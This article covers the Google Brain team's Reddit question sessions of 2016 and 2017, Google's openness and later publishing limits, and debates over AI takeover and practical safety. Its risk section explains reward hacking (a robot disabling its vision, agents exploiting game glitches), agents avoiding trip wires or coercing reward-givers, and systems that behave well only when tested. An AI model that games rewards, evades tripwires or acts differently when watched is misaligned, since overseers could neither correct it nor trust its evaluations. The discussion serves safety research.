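# The Google Brain team's question sessions on Reddit's r/MachineLearning, 2016 and 2017

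## The two sessions and the record they left

In August 2016, and again in 2017, researchers from Google Brain answered questions from the public on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum for machine learning researchers, engineers and students. Google Brain, led by Jeff Dean, was Google's in-house team for deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The 2016 answers touched on the team's research plans, its free software TensorFlow, its publications, diversity, privacy and the prospect of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain power that people could not take back. The press barely covered the 2017 session.

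Reddit users call such a session an AMA, for "Ask me anything". Named guests open a thread, members of the public post questions as comments, and the guests reply underneath. Readers vote comments up or down. The guests can read all the questions before they decide which ones to answer.

Other well-known researchers had already tried the format. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked part-time at Google, held a Reddit AMA in November 2014, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014). Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer, began one on 4 March and was still replying days later. The most popular question was why Schmidhuber's group did not post the code behind its competition wins, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. The research team at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, also took questions on Reddit, and Futurism published some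 of the replies.

r/MachineLearning had a mixed readership. TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016*, copied from the data science site KDnuggets, recommends the forum to both veteran scientists and beginners. KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, September* shows some of what readers voted for a month after the first session. A webcomic about linear regression came first with 602 votes. Google's release of about nine million labelled image links got 501, a $93.6 million Canadian grant for deep learning in Montreal got 455, and a new speech generator from DeepMind got 425. A beginner's account of learning the subject in a year got nearly as many.

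### Google Brain and DeepMind

According to *TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga, 2016), Google Brain began in 2011 to explore very large neural networks, both for research and for use in Google's products. By 2016, more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had used DistBelief, TensorFlow's predecessor, to put neural networks into products including Search, Maps, Translate and YouTube.

DeepMind started as an independent company in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, but it stayed separate from Google Brain until Google merged the two in 2023. In the summer of 2016 the public knew DeepMind mainly for AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March.

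According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA*, many people in the thread wanted to know why Google had two machine learning teams, Google Brain and DeepMind. The replies dealt mostly with how the two worked together. A Google Brain intern had helped shape the component that let AlphaGo learn by playing against itself. Staff from the two groups met regularly about health care, and Google Brain people travelled to DeepMind's offices fairly often, though the distance between California and London limited how closely they could collaborate. Google Brain had little to do with a third Google group, which worked on quantum computers, because the work was so different. The replies didn't quite explain why Google kept two deep learning teams, but Tom's Hardware gives the obvious reason, which is that Google had bought DeepMind.

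### The session of 11 August 2016

The team collected questions before it answered any. On 10 August the trade site Search Engine Roundtable announced, in *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016), that the thread was open and replies would come the next day. In the thread, the team introduced itself as a group of research scientists and engineers whose mission was "to make intelligent machines, and to use them to improve people's lives", and listed the staff who might reply. KDnuggets listed the AMA first in its round-ups for both July and August, which suggests that the thread had gathered votes for some days before the answers began.

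Besides Dean, the respondents included Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist who had helped found the team, and Zak Stone, the product manager for TensorFlow. Business Insider India's *You don't need to have a computer science degree from Stanford* (2016) highlighted how team members had reached Google. Chris Olah had left university after a year, partly to help a friend contest an arrest, and had then researched 3D printers on a fellowship. Martin Wattenberg had worked in journalism for six years. Doug Eck had studied English literature, and Dan Mané had studied philosophy. Hinton had taken a degree in experimental psychology and then spent a year as a carpenter. Corrado told readers that degrees mattered less than they might think in such a new field, and that good programming skills and college-level vector calculus and linear algebra were enough to begin.

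For *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA*, the blogger iamarchisha downloaded the thread with a program and looked up the team's education by hand. By that count, 78% of the team had doctorates, 34% had master's degrees and 95% had bachelor's degrees. The unusual careers were real, but readers who took Business Insider's headline as career advice would have misjudged their chances. The blogger also found that Dean replied more often than any colleague, and that around 40 questions, some 5% of the total, were about education for a career in machine learning. Those questions drew about one vote each.

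These are one blogger's counts, and the post does not explain how the questions were sorted. If 40 is 5%, the total was about 800. Search Engine Roundtable's *The AMA With Google Brain Team Teaches Us Google Won't Talk About RankBrain* (2016) counted 742 comments, including answers, on the morning after the session. The blogger's total therefore probably covers every comment in the thread, in which case more than 5% of the actual questions were about careers.

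The session ranked first by votes among all posts on r/MachineLearning in 2016, according to a TechFeed list that also included the news of AlphaGo's victory. A writer at Search Engine Roundtable was less pleased, having searched the comments for news of RankBrain, the machine learning system in Google's search engine, and found only two passing remarks.

### What the surviving reports leave out

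This account of what the team said relies on press and blog reports that quoted the threads, not on the threads themselves. Out of more than 700 comments, the reports quote about ten answers at any length, most of them by Dean or Corrado. Each outlet chose what suited its readers, so a search-industry site looked for answers about search and Business Insider for surprising careers. An answer about a technical point of network training may well have interested the forum more, but it had little chance of reaching a newspaper.

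Press reports also quoted selectively from single answers. Bhuiyan (2016), in *The Head of Google's Brain Team Is More Worried About Lack of Diversity*, quoted Dean dismissing fears of an AI takeover and then voicing concern about diversity. The Australian Computer Society's *Why AI Needs Diversity* (19 August 2016) reported the same reply but included his concern about "AI safety and policy", which Bhuiyan left out.

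The other problem is that the reports usually print an answer without the question that prompted it or the replies that followed, so readers often cannot tell whether a guest volunteered a view or was responding to a challenge. Paraphrase also introduces errors. Tom's Hardware describes Google as switching from a software package called Torch to TensorFlow, and Google Brain as needing help with the move. But Google Brain built TensorFlow, and its own earlier system was DistBelief. *A Tour of TensorFlow* (2016), which drew on correspondence with a member of DeepMind, makes clear that DeepMind was the group that gave up Torch. Direct quotations are therefore more reliable than summaries, and where two outlets quote the same reply, the longer version is the better source.

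### What the team said about its research

ACS gives the fullest report of the answers on research. Dean said the team favoured areas with large open problems, where a solution would make it possible to build "significantly more intelligent agents and systems". It organised many of its efforts around long-range themes that Dean called moonshots. One example he gave was algorithms that could understand, summarise and answer questions about long documents or collections of hundreds of documents. The team had no particular product in mind, but Dean expected success to be useful in many places.

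The team carried out other projects with Google's product groups or out of curiosity. Interns and members of the Brain Residency, a one-year research training programme that had just taken in its first group, also drew the team towards questions that excited the wider field. In a reply that Search Engine Roundtable quoted, Corrado described working on both practical and exploratory projects. One of them, DeViSE, tried to identify the object in a photograph after reading only the Wikipedia article about that object. Corrado called it "totally nutty research" and described another, RankBrain, as "totally practical". Corrado thought that moving between the two kinds of work made people more creative.

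In hindsight, Dean chose a good example. In 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design that later large language models depend on. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) names Google Brain as the paper's source. The transformer was first used for translation, so it can hardly be called the planned result of the moonshot, but it did lead to systems that answer questions about long documents. Two of the paper's authors, Ashish Vaswani and Noam Shazeer, left Google in late 2021 and founded their own companies. Olah also left Google, for OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic.

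Corrado also discussed how much data a learning system needs. Machine learning algorithms, Corrado said, are "wildly 'inefficient' data consumers" because they require vastly more examples than a person does to learn the same task. This made learning more from less data an exciting research problem, both inside and outside Google. But the amount needed depends heavily on the task. Recognising handwritten digits takes far less data than telling dog breeds apart in photographs, which takes less than summarising the plot of a film from watching it. Corrado thought people could already find enough data for many of the things they might want to do.

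Corrado's "personal conviction" was that making medical care more accurate and easier to get was the "single greatest opportunity for applied machine learning today". The example was diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Google Brain and DeepMind had both been working on medical uses, and Corrado spoke of "great results" in diagnosing the disease with deep learning. The reply as ACS quotes it includes no error rates or information about use in clinics, so it is evidence of the team's priorities but hardly of how well the system worked.

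Money was off limits. Dean would not put a figure on Google's investment in the team: "We don't reveal specifics about our budget."

The highest-voted answer was to a question about how the idea of dropout arose and whether it came from a moment of sudden insight. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random subset of a neural network's units each time the network processes a training example. Because no unit can depend on any particular other unit being present, the network is less likely to overfit, which means fitting the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

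iamarchisha reprinted the reply without the name of its writer, but it is almost certainly Hinton's. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) lists dropout among the ideas associated with Hinton, and the writer recalls a talk in Toronto, where Hinton was a professor, and work there with graduate students.

The reply described three such moments. In about 2004, Radford Neal, a statistician, suggested that the brain might be so big because it was learning a large ensemble, meaning many separate models whose outputs it could combine. Hinton thought this wasteful because every model would have to learn the same features separately. Then it occurred to him that the models could share neurons, with each model being the subset of neurons active at a given moment. A network of *n* neurons has 2<sup>*n*</sup> such subsets, so 20 neurons give more than a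 million models.

The second insight came from a visit to the bank. The tellers kept changing, and when Hinton asked one why, the teller did not know. Hinton guessed that defrauding the bank would require several employees to cooperate, and that moving staff around made this harder. He thought that randomly removing a different set of neurons on each example would similarly prevent "conspiracies" among them and so reduce overfitting.

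Hinton tried the technique in 2004, by his own account "rather sloppily". It worked no better than the usual remedy of keeping the squares of the network's connection weights small, and he forgot about it. In 2011 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto on the idea that sexual reproduction exists to break up complex co-adaptations, in which genes come to depend on one another's presence. Hinton recognized the same abstract idea, repeated the experiment with graduate students, and this time showed that the technique, which later came into wide use, worked very well.

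### The 2017 session

The only evidence for the second session is a sentence in *Meet a few of our machine learning makers* (Welch, 2017), a post published on Google's company blog on 8 November 2017. In it, Welch pointed readers to the team's "recent Reddit AMA" and, separately, to the one from 2016. The post gives no date for the later session, so it can be placed only in 2017, before 8 November. The post also names no participants and repeats none of the answers, and searches in English and Chinese found no press or blog report that quotes the session. No statement about AI risk, openness or anything else can therefore safely be credited to it.

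The team did describe its research elsewhere that year. In *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, posted on 13 September, Dean (2017) wrote that Brain researchers set their own agendas and that much of the team worked only on advancing machine learning. An undated Google mission page contrasts this freedom with the "hybrid" approach of some other Google teams, which tied research more closely to products. Both texts are consistent with what Dean said on Reddit in 2016 about moonshots and curiosity, but they are prepared statements, and Dean's post does not mention the AMA.

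## Openness: why Google Brain published its research and gave away TensorFlow

Google Brain gave away its research results and the software behind them, both of which a company might have kept for itself. The AMA was part of the same effort. *The Google Brain Team* (Dean, 2017), a review of the previous year, listed the 2016 session under community involvement, alongside a free online course in deep learning and the Brain Residency.

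No press report of that session quotes an answer about why the team published its work. The only reported answer about TensorFlow, in Tom's Hardware, concerns practical help with the move from Torch. This section therefore takes the team's reasons from its blog posts, slides and web pages, which are company statements. Google wrote some of them partly to attract recruits, and readers could not ask the writers follow-up questions as they could on Reddit.

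### The team's own case

The team mainly argued that open publication speeds up the whole field. On the team's mission page, Google called openly sharing research "critical to a healthy exchange of ideas", which drives progress. When a laboratory publishes a method, the pace of improvement no longer depends only on its own staff, because other groups can find faults in the method and improve it, and the laboratory can then use their improvements.

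The team also defended letting researchers choose their own topics. In the September 2017 post, Dean argued that the biggest problems in machine learning require "the broadest exploration of new ideas". Google wrote on the mission page that many advances might take years to become useful, so the team worked on both basic and applied projects.

Translation is a good example. Late in 2014, three Brain researchers published a way to train a network to turn one sequence of words into another. The team used it in 2015 to write captions for images and to parse sentences. In 2016, after many improvements, it replaced the old algorithms in Google Translate. By Dean's figures, the new system closed the gap between the old one and human translators by up to 85% for some pairs of languages. Google got a much better product out of research that competitors had been free to read for nearly two years.

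### Making results easier to reproduce

A published paper is often not enough for another group to reproduce a result. Authors leave out small choices, such as how they prepared the data or how quickly they adjusted the network's weights, and these can change the outcome. Readers of r/MachineLearning cared about this enough to ask Schmidhuber about unreleased code. If the authors share their code, other groups can look up most of what the paper omits.

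When Dean and Monga announced TensorFlow's release in November 2015, they explained that Google Brain's earlier system, DistBelief, depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that sharing research code outside the company was "nearly impossible". They promised that the team would share TensorFlow versions of its published ideas. Google chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the software, even in commercial products.

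Dean, in *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, a set of slides from 2017, included part of a program for recognising handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and the program calculates

*y* = softmax(*xW* + *b*)

Here *x* holds the pixel values, *W* is a 784-by-10 grid of weights, and *b* is a list of ten other adjustable numbers called biases. The softmax function turns the ten resulting scores into probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to one.

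TensorFlow converts this line into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and the connections between nodes carry arrays of numbers called tensors. To train the network, the software uses the graph to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. It can also place nodes on different processors, adding a "send" and a "receive" operation wherever data has to pass between processors. The same description of the network can run on a phone, a desktop computer or a large cluster, so an outsider could run a Google researcher's code without Google's data centres.

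This worked better for small experiments than for large ones. Dean's slides describe computations spread over hundreds of machines and thousands of graphics cards. Few universities could have repeated such computations, even with good code.

### How much the team shared

Dean counted 27 papers by the team in 2016 at ICML, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. The 2017 figures on Google's mission page add up to 62 papers, and the conferences accepted the team's submissions at a higher rate than average.

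| Conference in 2017 | Team papers accepted | Team's acceptance rate | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 23 | 42% | 20% |
| ICML | 19 | 61% | 25% |
| ICLR | 20 | 56% | 40% |

A third of the team's 2017 papers had at least one author from another institution, according to Dean's September post, and about a quarter had an intern as an author. The 27 members of the first Brain Residency helped write more than 40 papers that leading conferences accepted. These counts cannot show how open the team was, because nobody outside Google knew how much work it had never submitted.

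TensorFlow spread quickly. Google's *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year* (2016) reports more than 480 direct contributors, including Google's own staff. For version 1.0, released in February 2017, Dean's slides give more than 475 contributors from outside Google. By then about 7,000 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had TensorFlow in their titles, and Toronto, Berkeley and Stanford were using it in courses.

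Hundreds of people outside Google had contributed changes to TensorFlow. That count does not show how much of it they built, because a contributor may have written thousands of lines or only corrected a spelling mistake.

### What Google got in return

Openness also helped Google recruit. Researchers build their careers on published papers, so a company that forbids publication will struggle to hire the best researchers. Google's mission page describes the team's research freedom and publications, and invites readers to apply for a job. More than 2,200 people applied for the 27 places in the first Brain Residency, or about 80 for each place.

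Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, a competitor, and wrote the newsletter *Import AI*, saw two further advantages for Google. In *Issue 59*, from September 2017, he argued that TensorFlow had become the default choice for newcomers, for Google's own staff and for established teams elsewhere. He wrote that whoever controls the language used to discuss a subject has great influence over it, and that Google had been able to "insert subtle directional pressure on the AI field".

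The other advantage was commercial. Google rents out computing power through its cloud services, and Clark noted that many of these services either required TensorFlow or ran faster with it. One example was the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google designed for neural networks. Programmers who learned TensorFlow were therefore more likely to become customers.

Google's own statements support much of this. Dean's review of 2016 mentioned that Google's cloud offered TensorFlow as a managed service, and the 2017 slides listed a "common platform" for machine learning among the project's goals. Dean and Clark agreed that Google wanted everyone to use the same software, but Dean presented this as a benefit to everyone, while Clark pointed out how much of the benefit went to Google.

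Clark's claim about steering research is harder to assess, because Clark gave no example of TensorFlow pushing a project in a particular direction, but it could have happened. TensorFlow at that time normally required programmers to define the whole graph before running it, which was awkward for networks whose structure changed from one sentence to the next. PyTorch, a rival package from Facebook, built the graph as the program ran. O'Reilly's *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch* lists this as an attraction for people who worked with text and time series. Researchers who stayed with TensorFlow may have tried fewer such networks.

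But Google shared valuable ideas long before it had cloud customers to win. A reviewer in the London Review of Books (2025) recalls that in 2004 Dean and a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat, published a paper on MapReduce, Google's system for dividing a computation among thousands of machines and coping when some of them crashed. The reviewer found it "astonishing" that Google had published its solution to such a central problem. Selling cloud services cannot explain that decision, though recruiting might.

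### Competitors respond with free software of their own

In September 2017 Facebook and Microsoft launched the Open Neural Network Exchange, or ONNX, evidently to counter TensorFlow's popularity. ONNX was a common format for describing neural networks, so a developer could build a network in one package and run it in another. At launch it supported Microsoft's CNTK and Facebook's PyTorch and Caffe2, but not TensorFlow. Chip makers could also tune their hardware for the one format and so improve several packages at once.

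Amazon and Apple similarly worked together on a way to translate networks from MXNet, Amazon's package, into CoreML, the format Apple required for AI features on its phones and computers. Clark thought ONNX gave developers a reason to join but did not penalize those who stayed away.

Also in September 2017, fast.ai, an organisation that teaches deep learning through practical projects, dropped TensorFlow. Clark reported in *Issue 60* that, after 1,000 hours of evaluation, fast.ai had decided to write all its new courses in Facebook's PyTorch. Its earlier courses had used TensorFlow with Keras, a simpler layer on top. The second fast.ai course asked students to read recent papers and program the methods themselves, which the teachers found easier in PyTorch because students could use ordinary Python code throughout. Google Brain had released TensorFlow partly to help people reproduce published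 research, and fast.ai had decided that PyTorch did this better.

PyTorch later overtook TensorFlow in published research. Google's early lead had not locked researchers in, since the alternatives were also free and switching mainly meant learning a new package and rewriting old code.

### Publishing once rivals could profit

While publishing did Google little harm, a lab that believed in openness and a company that merely found it useful would have behaved in much the same way. The harder test, which came with the transformer, was whether Google would keep publishing once a competitor could turn its ideas into a product that threatened its own. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describes how OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's design. ChatGPT later took Google by surprise, and Google declared a "code red" and reorganised.

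In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from when Google's Gemini 2 language model was new, the host asked whether Google should have kept the transformer to itself. Shazeer, who had by then returned to Google, was glad it had spread. Shazeer thought that AI was not a "fixed pie", so other companies' gains need not be Google's losses, and that Google had probably needed to see what others did with the idea before it understood how big the opportunity was.

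But Shazeer added that "these days we do publish a little less of what we're doing". Dean said Google published some techniques openly to advance the field. It put others into a product first and published a paper afterwards, as it had with low-light photography on its Pixel phones, or gave only a general description. He also said, "Some things we think are super critical we might not publish."

Researchers had also lost some of their freedom to choose projects. Shazeer recalled that at Google Brain, basically everyone had received an equal credit for computer chips, and colleagues could pool their credits. For Gemini, leaders assigned most of the chips. Shazeer thought the Gemini method led to more collaboration and less duplicated work, but also gave people a reason to insist that a project was going well when they should have dropped it. Shazeer expected Google to mix the two methods in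 future.

The *Financial Times*, which interviewed current and former staff, reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, the merged laboratory, had tightened its limits on publishing research. Google already required researchers to get internal approval before submitting a paper, and this review had been the subject of a public dispute in 2020 over a paper critical of language models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarised the newspaper's report, the laboratory made the review stricter for papers that might interest competitors. Managers delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, including papers that revealed sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with rival models.

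Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the claim about unflattering results and adds that the laboratory held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, it did so to avoid seeming hostile. Márquez quotes one researcher from the same report as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Another called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some staff left over the restrictions. Their departures support the view that the freedom to publish had helped Google hire.

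DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with the academic world, but it acknowledged that the policy had changed.

All three summaries depend on one newspaper's interviews, mostly with unnamed people, so they do not confirm one another. Dean and Shazeer spoke on the record and support the general claim that Google publishes less. They did not mention a six-month delay or the blocking of unflattering results. That last allegation is the most serious for other scientists, because they will think Gemini better than it is if Google publishes only the comparisons that Gemini wins, whereas they can't be misled in this way by a technique that Google keeps secret and they have to find for themselves.

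Google therefore seems to have stopped publishing some of its most valuable work once rivals could profit from it, while continuing to publish much else. The team may well have meant what it wrote in 2017, when far less money was at stake. ITdaily traces the new policy to the 2023 merger, but the merger came only months after ChatGPT's launch, so its effect is hard to separate from that of competition.

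### Models and the latest changes at Google

Google has also been selective about which trained models it releases. In 2016 Google Brain released some of its best image-recognition models for anyone to use, but Google later kept a chatbot called Meena inside the company, where staff chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. Dean told the Dwarkesh Podcast that such models got too many facts wrong for a search company and sometimes said offensive things, and that Google had not appreciated how useful they could be for other tasks.

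After Google began releasing Gemini models, critics complained that it disclosed too little about them. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, which concerned the model's late safety report.

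Dean left Google in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean was founding a company called Discovery Loop with Ghemawat and two other Google researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. On the same day, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman.

Nolan (2026) interviewed DeepMind engineers for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They expected the laboratory to lose some of its independence from Google, but a Google spokesperson said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". Nolan reported no change to the publication rules. Google had by then missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which the engineers blamed on the company's neglect of coding abilities, not on a decision to keep the model secret.

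## Risk: takeover dismissed, practical safety accepted

In 2016, Dean discussed an AI takeover in reply to a question that cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li on humanistic thinking in AI. He wrote that he was "personally not worried about an AI apocalypse", which he considered "a completely made-up fear". Bhuiyan, writing for the technology site Recode, moved directly from this remark to Dean's concern about diversity and left out his concern about "AI safety and policy", which ACS reported.

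Recode's readers would have concluded that the only danger Dean saw was in the narrow range of people building the technology. Bhuiyan encouraged that reading by adding that takeover was "not an issue at all". Readers of ACS would have learned that Dean rejected the takeover scenario but still thought AI safety needed attention.

It is unclear from the reports why they differ. Bhuiyan may have cut a phrase, ACS may have joined words from two replies, or Dean may have edited the comment after one reporter had copied it. The ACS version fits the team's work better, because three Google Brain researchers had helped write a research agenda on AI safety seven weeks earlier. Both outlets also say Dean wanted "humanistic" AI, but none of his quoted sentences contains the word, so it probably came from the question.

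### The case for ignoring takeover

In the quoted reply, Dean gives no argument for calling the fear made up. John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, came closer to giving one at a technology conference in San Francisco in September 2017. According to Huddleston (2017), in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*, Giannandrea called the leap from current AI to superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" and said AI systems were "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child". IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned* contrasts this with a warning by Tesla head Elon Musk that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation".

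The argument for dropping the subject starts from the programs of the time, which could translate text or label photographs but did only the jobs that engineers had trained them for. Nobody could describe the design of a machine able to seize power, so nobody could experiment on one or test a defence against it. Researchers and lawmakers have limited time, and any they spent on an imaginary machine could not go to fixing the faults of real ones. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

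In *Transcript*, a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) found the comparison odd. Conn replied that overpopulation is a real problem, and that if people can solve it now, they will not have to face it later. Conn acknowledged that planning so far ahead might cost too much.

Giannandrea's comparison is also limited to the systems of 2017, while people who worried about takeover were mostly talking about later ones. It is a reason to wait only if those later systems are a long way off.

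In a 2017 interview for Gigaom's *Voices in AI*, Dean guessed that systems with "pretty broad kinds of intelligence" might arrive in twenty or thirty years, though he had "high error bars" on the estimate. He put the computing systems of the day at about the level of a newt. He thought they lacked the ability to learn a hundred thousand tasks and then pick up the next one without help from a human expert.

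The interviewer asked Dean whether a world close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly a person's range of abilities, would be good for humanity. Dean said it would "almost uniformly be good". He compared it to the shift from farming to industry, which freed most people to do other work. He accepted that some uses would be "not so great" and that job losses would be uneven. The interviewer did not ask about takeover.

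Dean's own estimate of twenty or thirty years was a reason not to panic in 2016, but it hardly shows that the fear was invented, because that is within a young researcher's working life.

### Safety as a set of engineering problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focused instead on accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They left out deliberate misuse, as well as privacy and fairness, which they supported as separate fields of work.

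Amodei and colleagues deliberately set extreme scenarios aside. Much of the public debate had dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. They thought that people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in such machines, and that bringing them in led to imprecise speculation. They preferred problems that researchers could experiment on right away, and they believed this work would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

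Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. They illustrated all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers one task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
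| Reward hacking | The agent earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure | It disables its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check every decision | It must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking each time |
| Safe exploration | Trying something new can do serious damage | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
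| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | It cleans an office with harsh methods learned on a factory floor |

The first two problems arise because the designer wrote down the wrong goal. With scalable oversight, the designer knows the right goal, but checking the agent's behavior against it takes too many resources to do often. The last two can occur even when the goal is right, because the agent is still learning or learned from unsuitable data.

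#### Side effects

Subtracting points for breaking vases would protect only the vases. An office contains many other things that a robot could damage, and nobody can list them all. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state of the room at the start and *s*<sub>i</sub> is its state now, the designer could subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between them, *d*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>).

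This fails because the robot would lose points whenever anything changed, whoever had caused it, so it would also try to stop people from moving things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, since it might drop the box if it stopped suddenly. The result also depends on how the designer measures the difference between the two states of the room, since a spinning fan may count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

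#### Reward hacking

A reward is usually a stand-in for what the designer wants. Suppose an office generally gets cleaner as a cleaning robot uses more bleach, so the designer rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

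Amodei and colleagues also cited real cases. In one experiment, a computer search for a circuit that would keep time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby PC. Reinforcement learning agents had already found glitches that let them win video games. Amodei and colleagues expected such behaviour to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, because complicated systems have more loopholes. They also noted that an agent that has found an easy source of reward is unlikely to stop exploiting it.

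"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested about ten partial remedies for agents that cheat to earn reward. Capping the reward would discourage extreme strategies with huge payoffs, but a cleaning robot could still close its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. Combining several measures of success would make cheating harder, unless one trick raised all of them. Designers could also plant a "trip wire", a loophole left open on purpose, and halt any agent that used it.

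#### Oversight and unfamiliar conditions

For scalable oversight, the paper proposes letting an agent see its reward only some of the time. The agent would have to learn which easily observed signs predict a person's careful judgement. For a cleaning robot, visible dirt might be a good enough sign in most rooms. Occasional detailed inspections would discourage it from hiding rubbish under a rug, because they would reveal the rubbish.

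Distributional shift allows for some simple mathematics. Let *p*(*x*) be how often an input *x* occurs in training and *q*(*x*) how often it occurs in use. One known method gives each training example the weight

*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

If noisy recordings make up 5% of a speech system's training data but 50% of its input in use, reweighting the training data gives each noisy example a weight of ten. This method assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in training and in use, which designers often can't check. It also breaks down for inputs that are very rare in training, because their weights become enormous. Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that fail in this way while remaining confident, because nobody then knows to step in.

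#### How people received the paper

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post for Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI by the end of August, told Conn the reception had been better than expected. Even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had spoken out against worrying about long-term risk, was quoted in the press as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought such critics had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper gave them something to work on.

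Amodei did not dismiss the fear of takeover. If a system more powerful than humans had the same five problems, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios" described by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written about superintelligence. He called the difference from Bostrom's camp "more tactical". Researchers learn by testing an idea, seeing which part fails and trying again, and in 2016 they could do that only with existing systems.

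DeepMind soon built such tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated environments for side effects, reward hacking and related problems. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they were given, but failed the tests of whether they did what the designers wanted. According to the paper, this was unsurprising because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the problem. The tests confirmed that the faults occurred in ordinary algorithms, though only in toy settings.

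Four years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a new list of research problems. Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both papers. The new list covers withstanding hazards, spotting them, steering ML systems, and reducing dangers in how people deploy those systems. Large models were in wide use by then, so the subject could seem practical without the example of a cleaning robot.

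### The case for early work on takeover

The physicist Stephen Hawking had discussed takeover on Reddit ten months before the Google Brain session. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints a question from a teacher of AI who thought the media exaggerated the danger. The teacher believed the real danger was that any complicated code can behave unpredictably in rare cases. Hawking, who took takeover more seriously, replied that the risk was competence rather than malice, because a system extremely good at reaching its goals would be dangerous if those goals conflicted with ours.

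*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains much of the material for this argument, although its authors chose not to pursue it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward. They also warned that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere.

Together these points cast doubt on relying on ordinary engineering methods. Engineers make aircraft and bridges safer by studying what went wrong with earlier ones. This works if people can detect the faults and survive them. If a system behaved well whenever it detected a test, and badly once nobody could stop it, its makers would have no earlier failure to learn from. Anyone who thinks such a system is possible has a good reason to start working on safety before it exists.

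In 2016 the argument that AI could take over rested on several assumptions that nobody could check. A system would need the skill to deceive its makers and a goal that deceiving them would serve, and every safeguard would have to fail at once. Dean and Giannandrea could fairly ask for evidence of any of these assumptions.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement comes down to how soon capable systems would arrive, and whether ordinary engineering would catch their failures in time.

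Progress has been faster than the sceptics suggested. In 2017 Dean told Gigaom how useful it would be to have an "intelligent sidekick" that could find and summarise all the papers on a subject in twenty seconds. Software that does something close to this is now common. At a 2025 event recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Dean predicted AI systems at the level of junior engineers within a year. That forecast was about right, since agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His guess of twenty or thirty years for broad intelligence could still prove correct, depending on what counts as broad, but comparing AI to a four-year-old is no longer a good reason to put the subject off.

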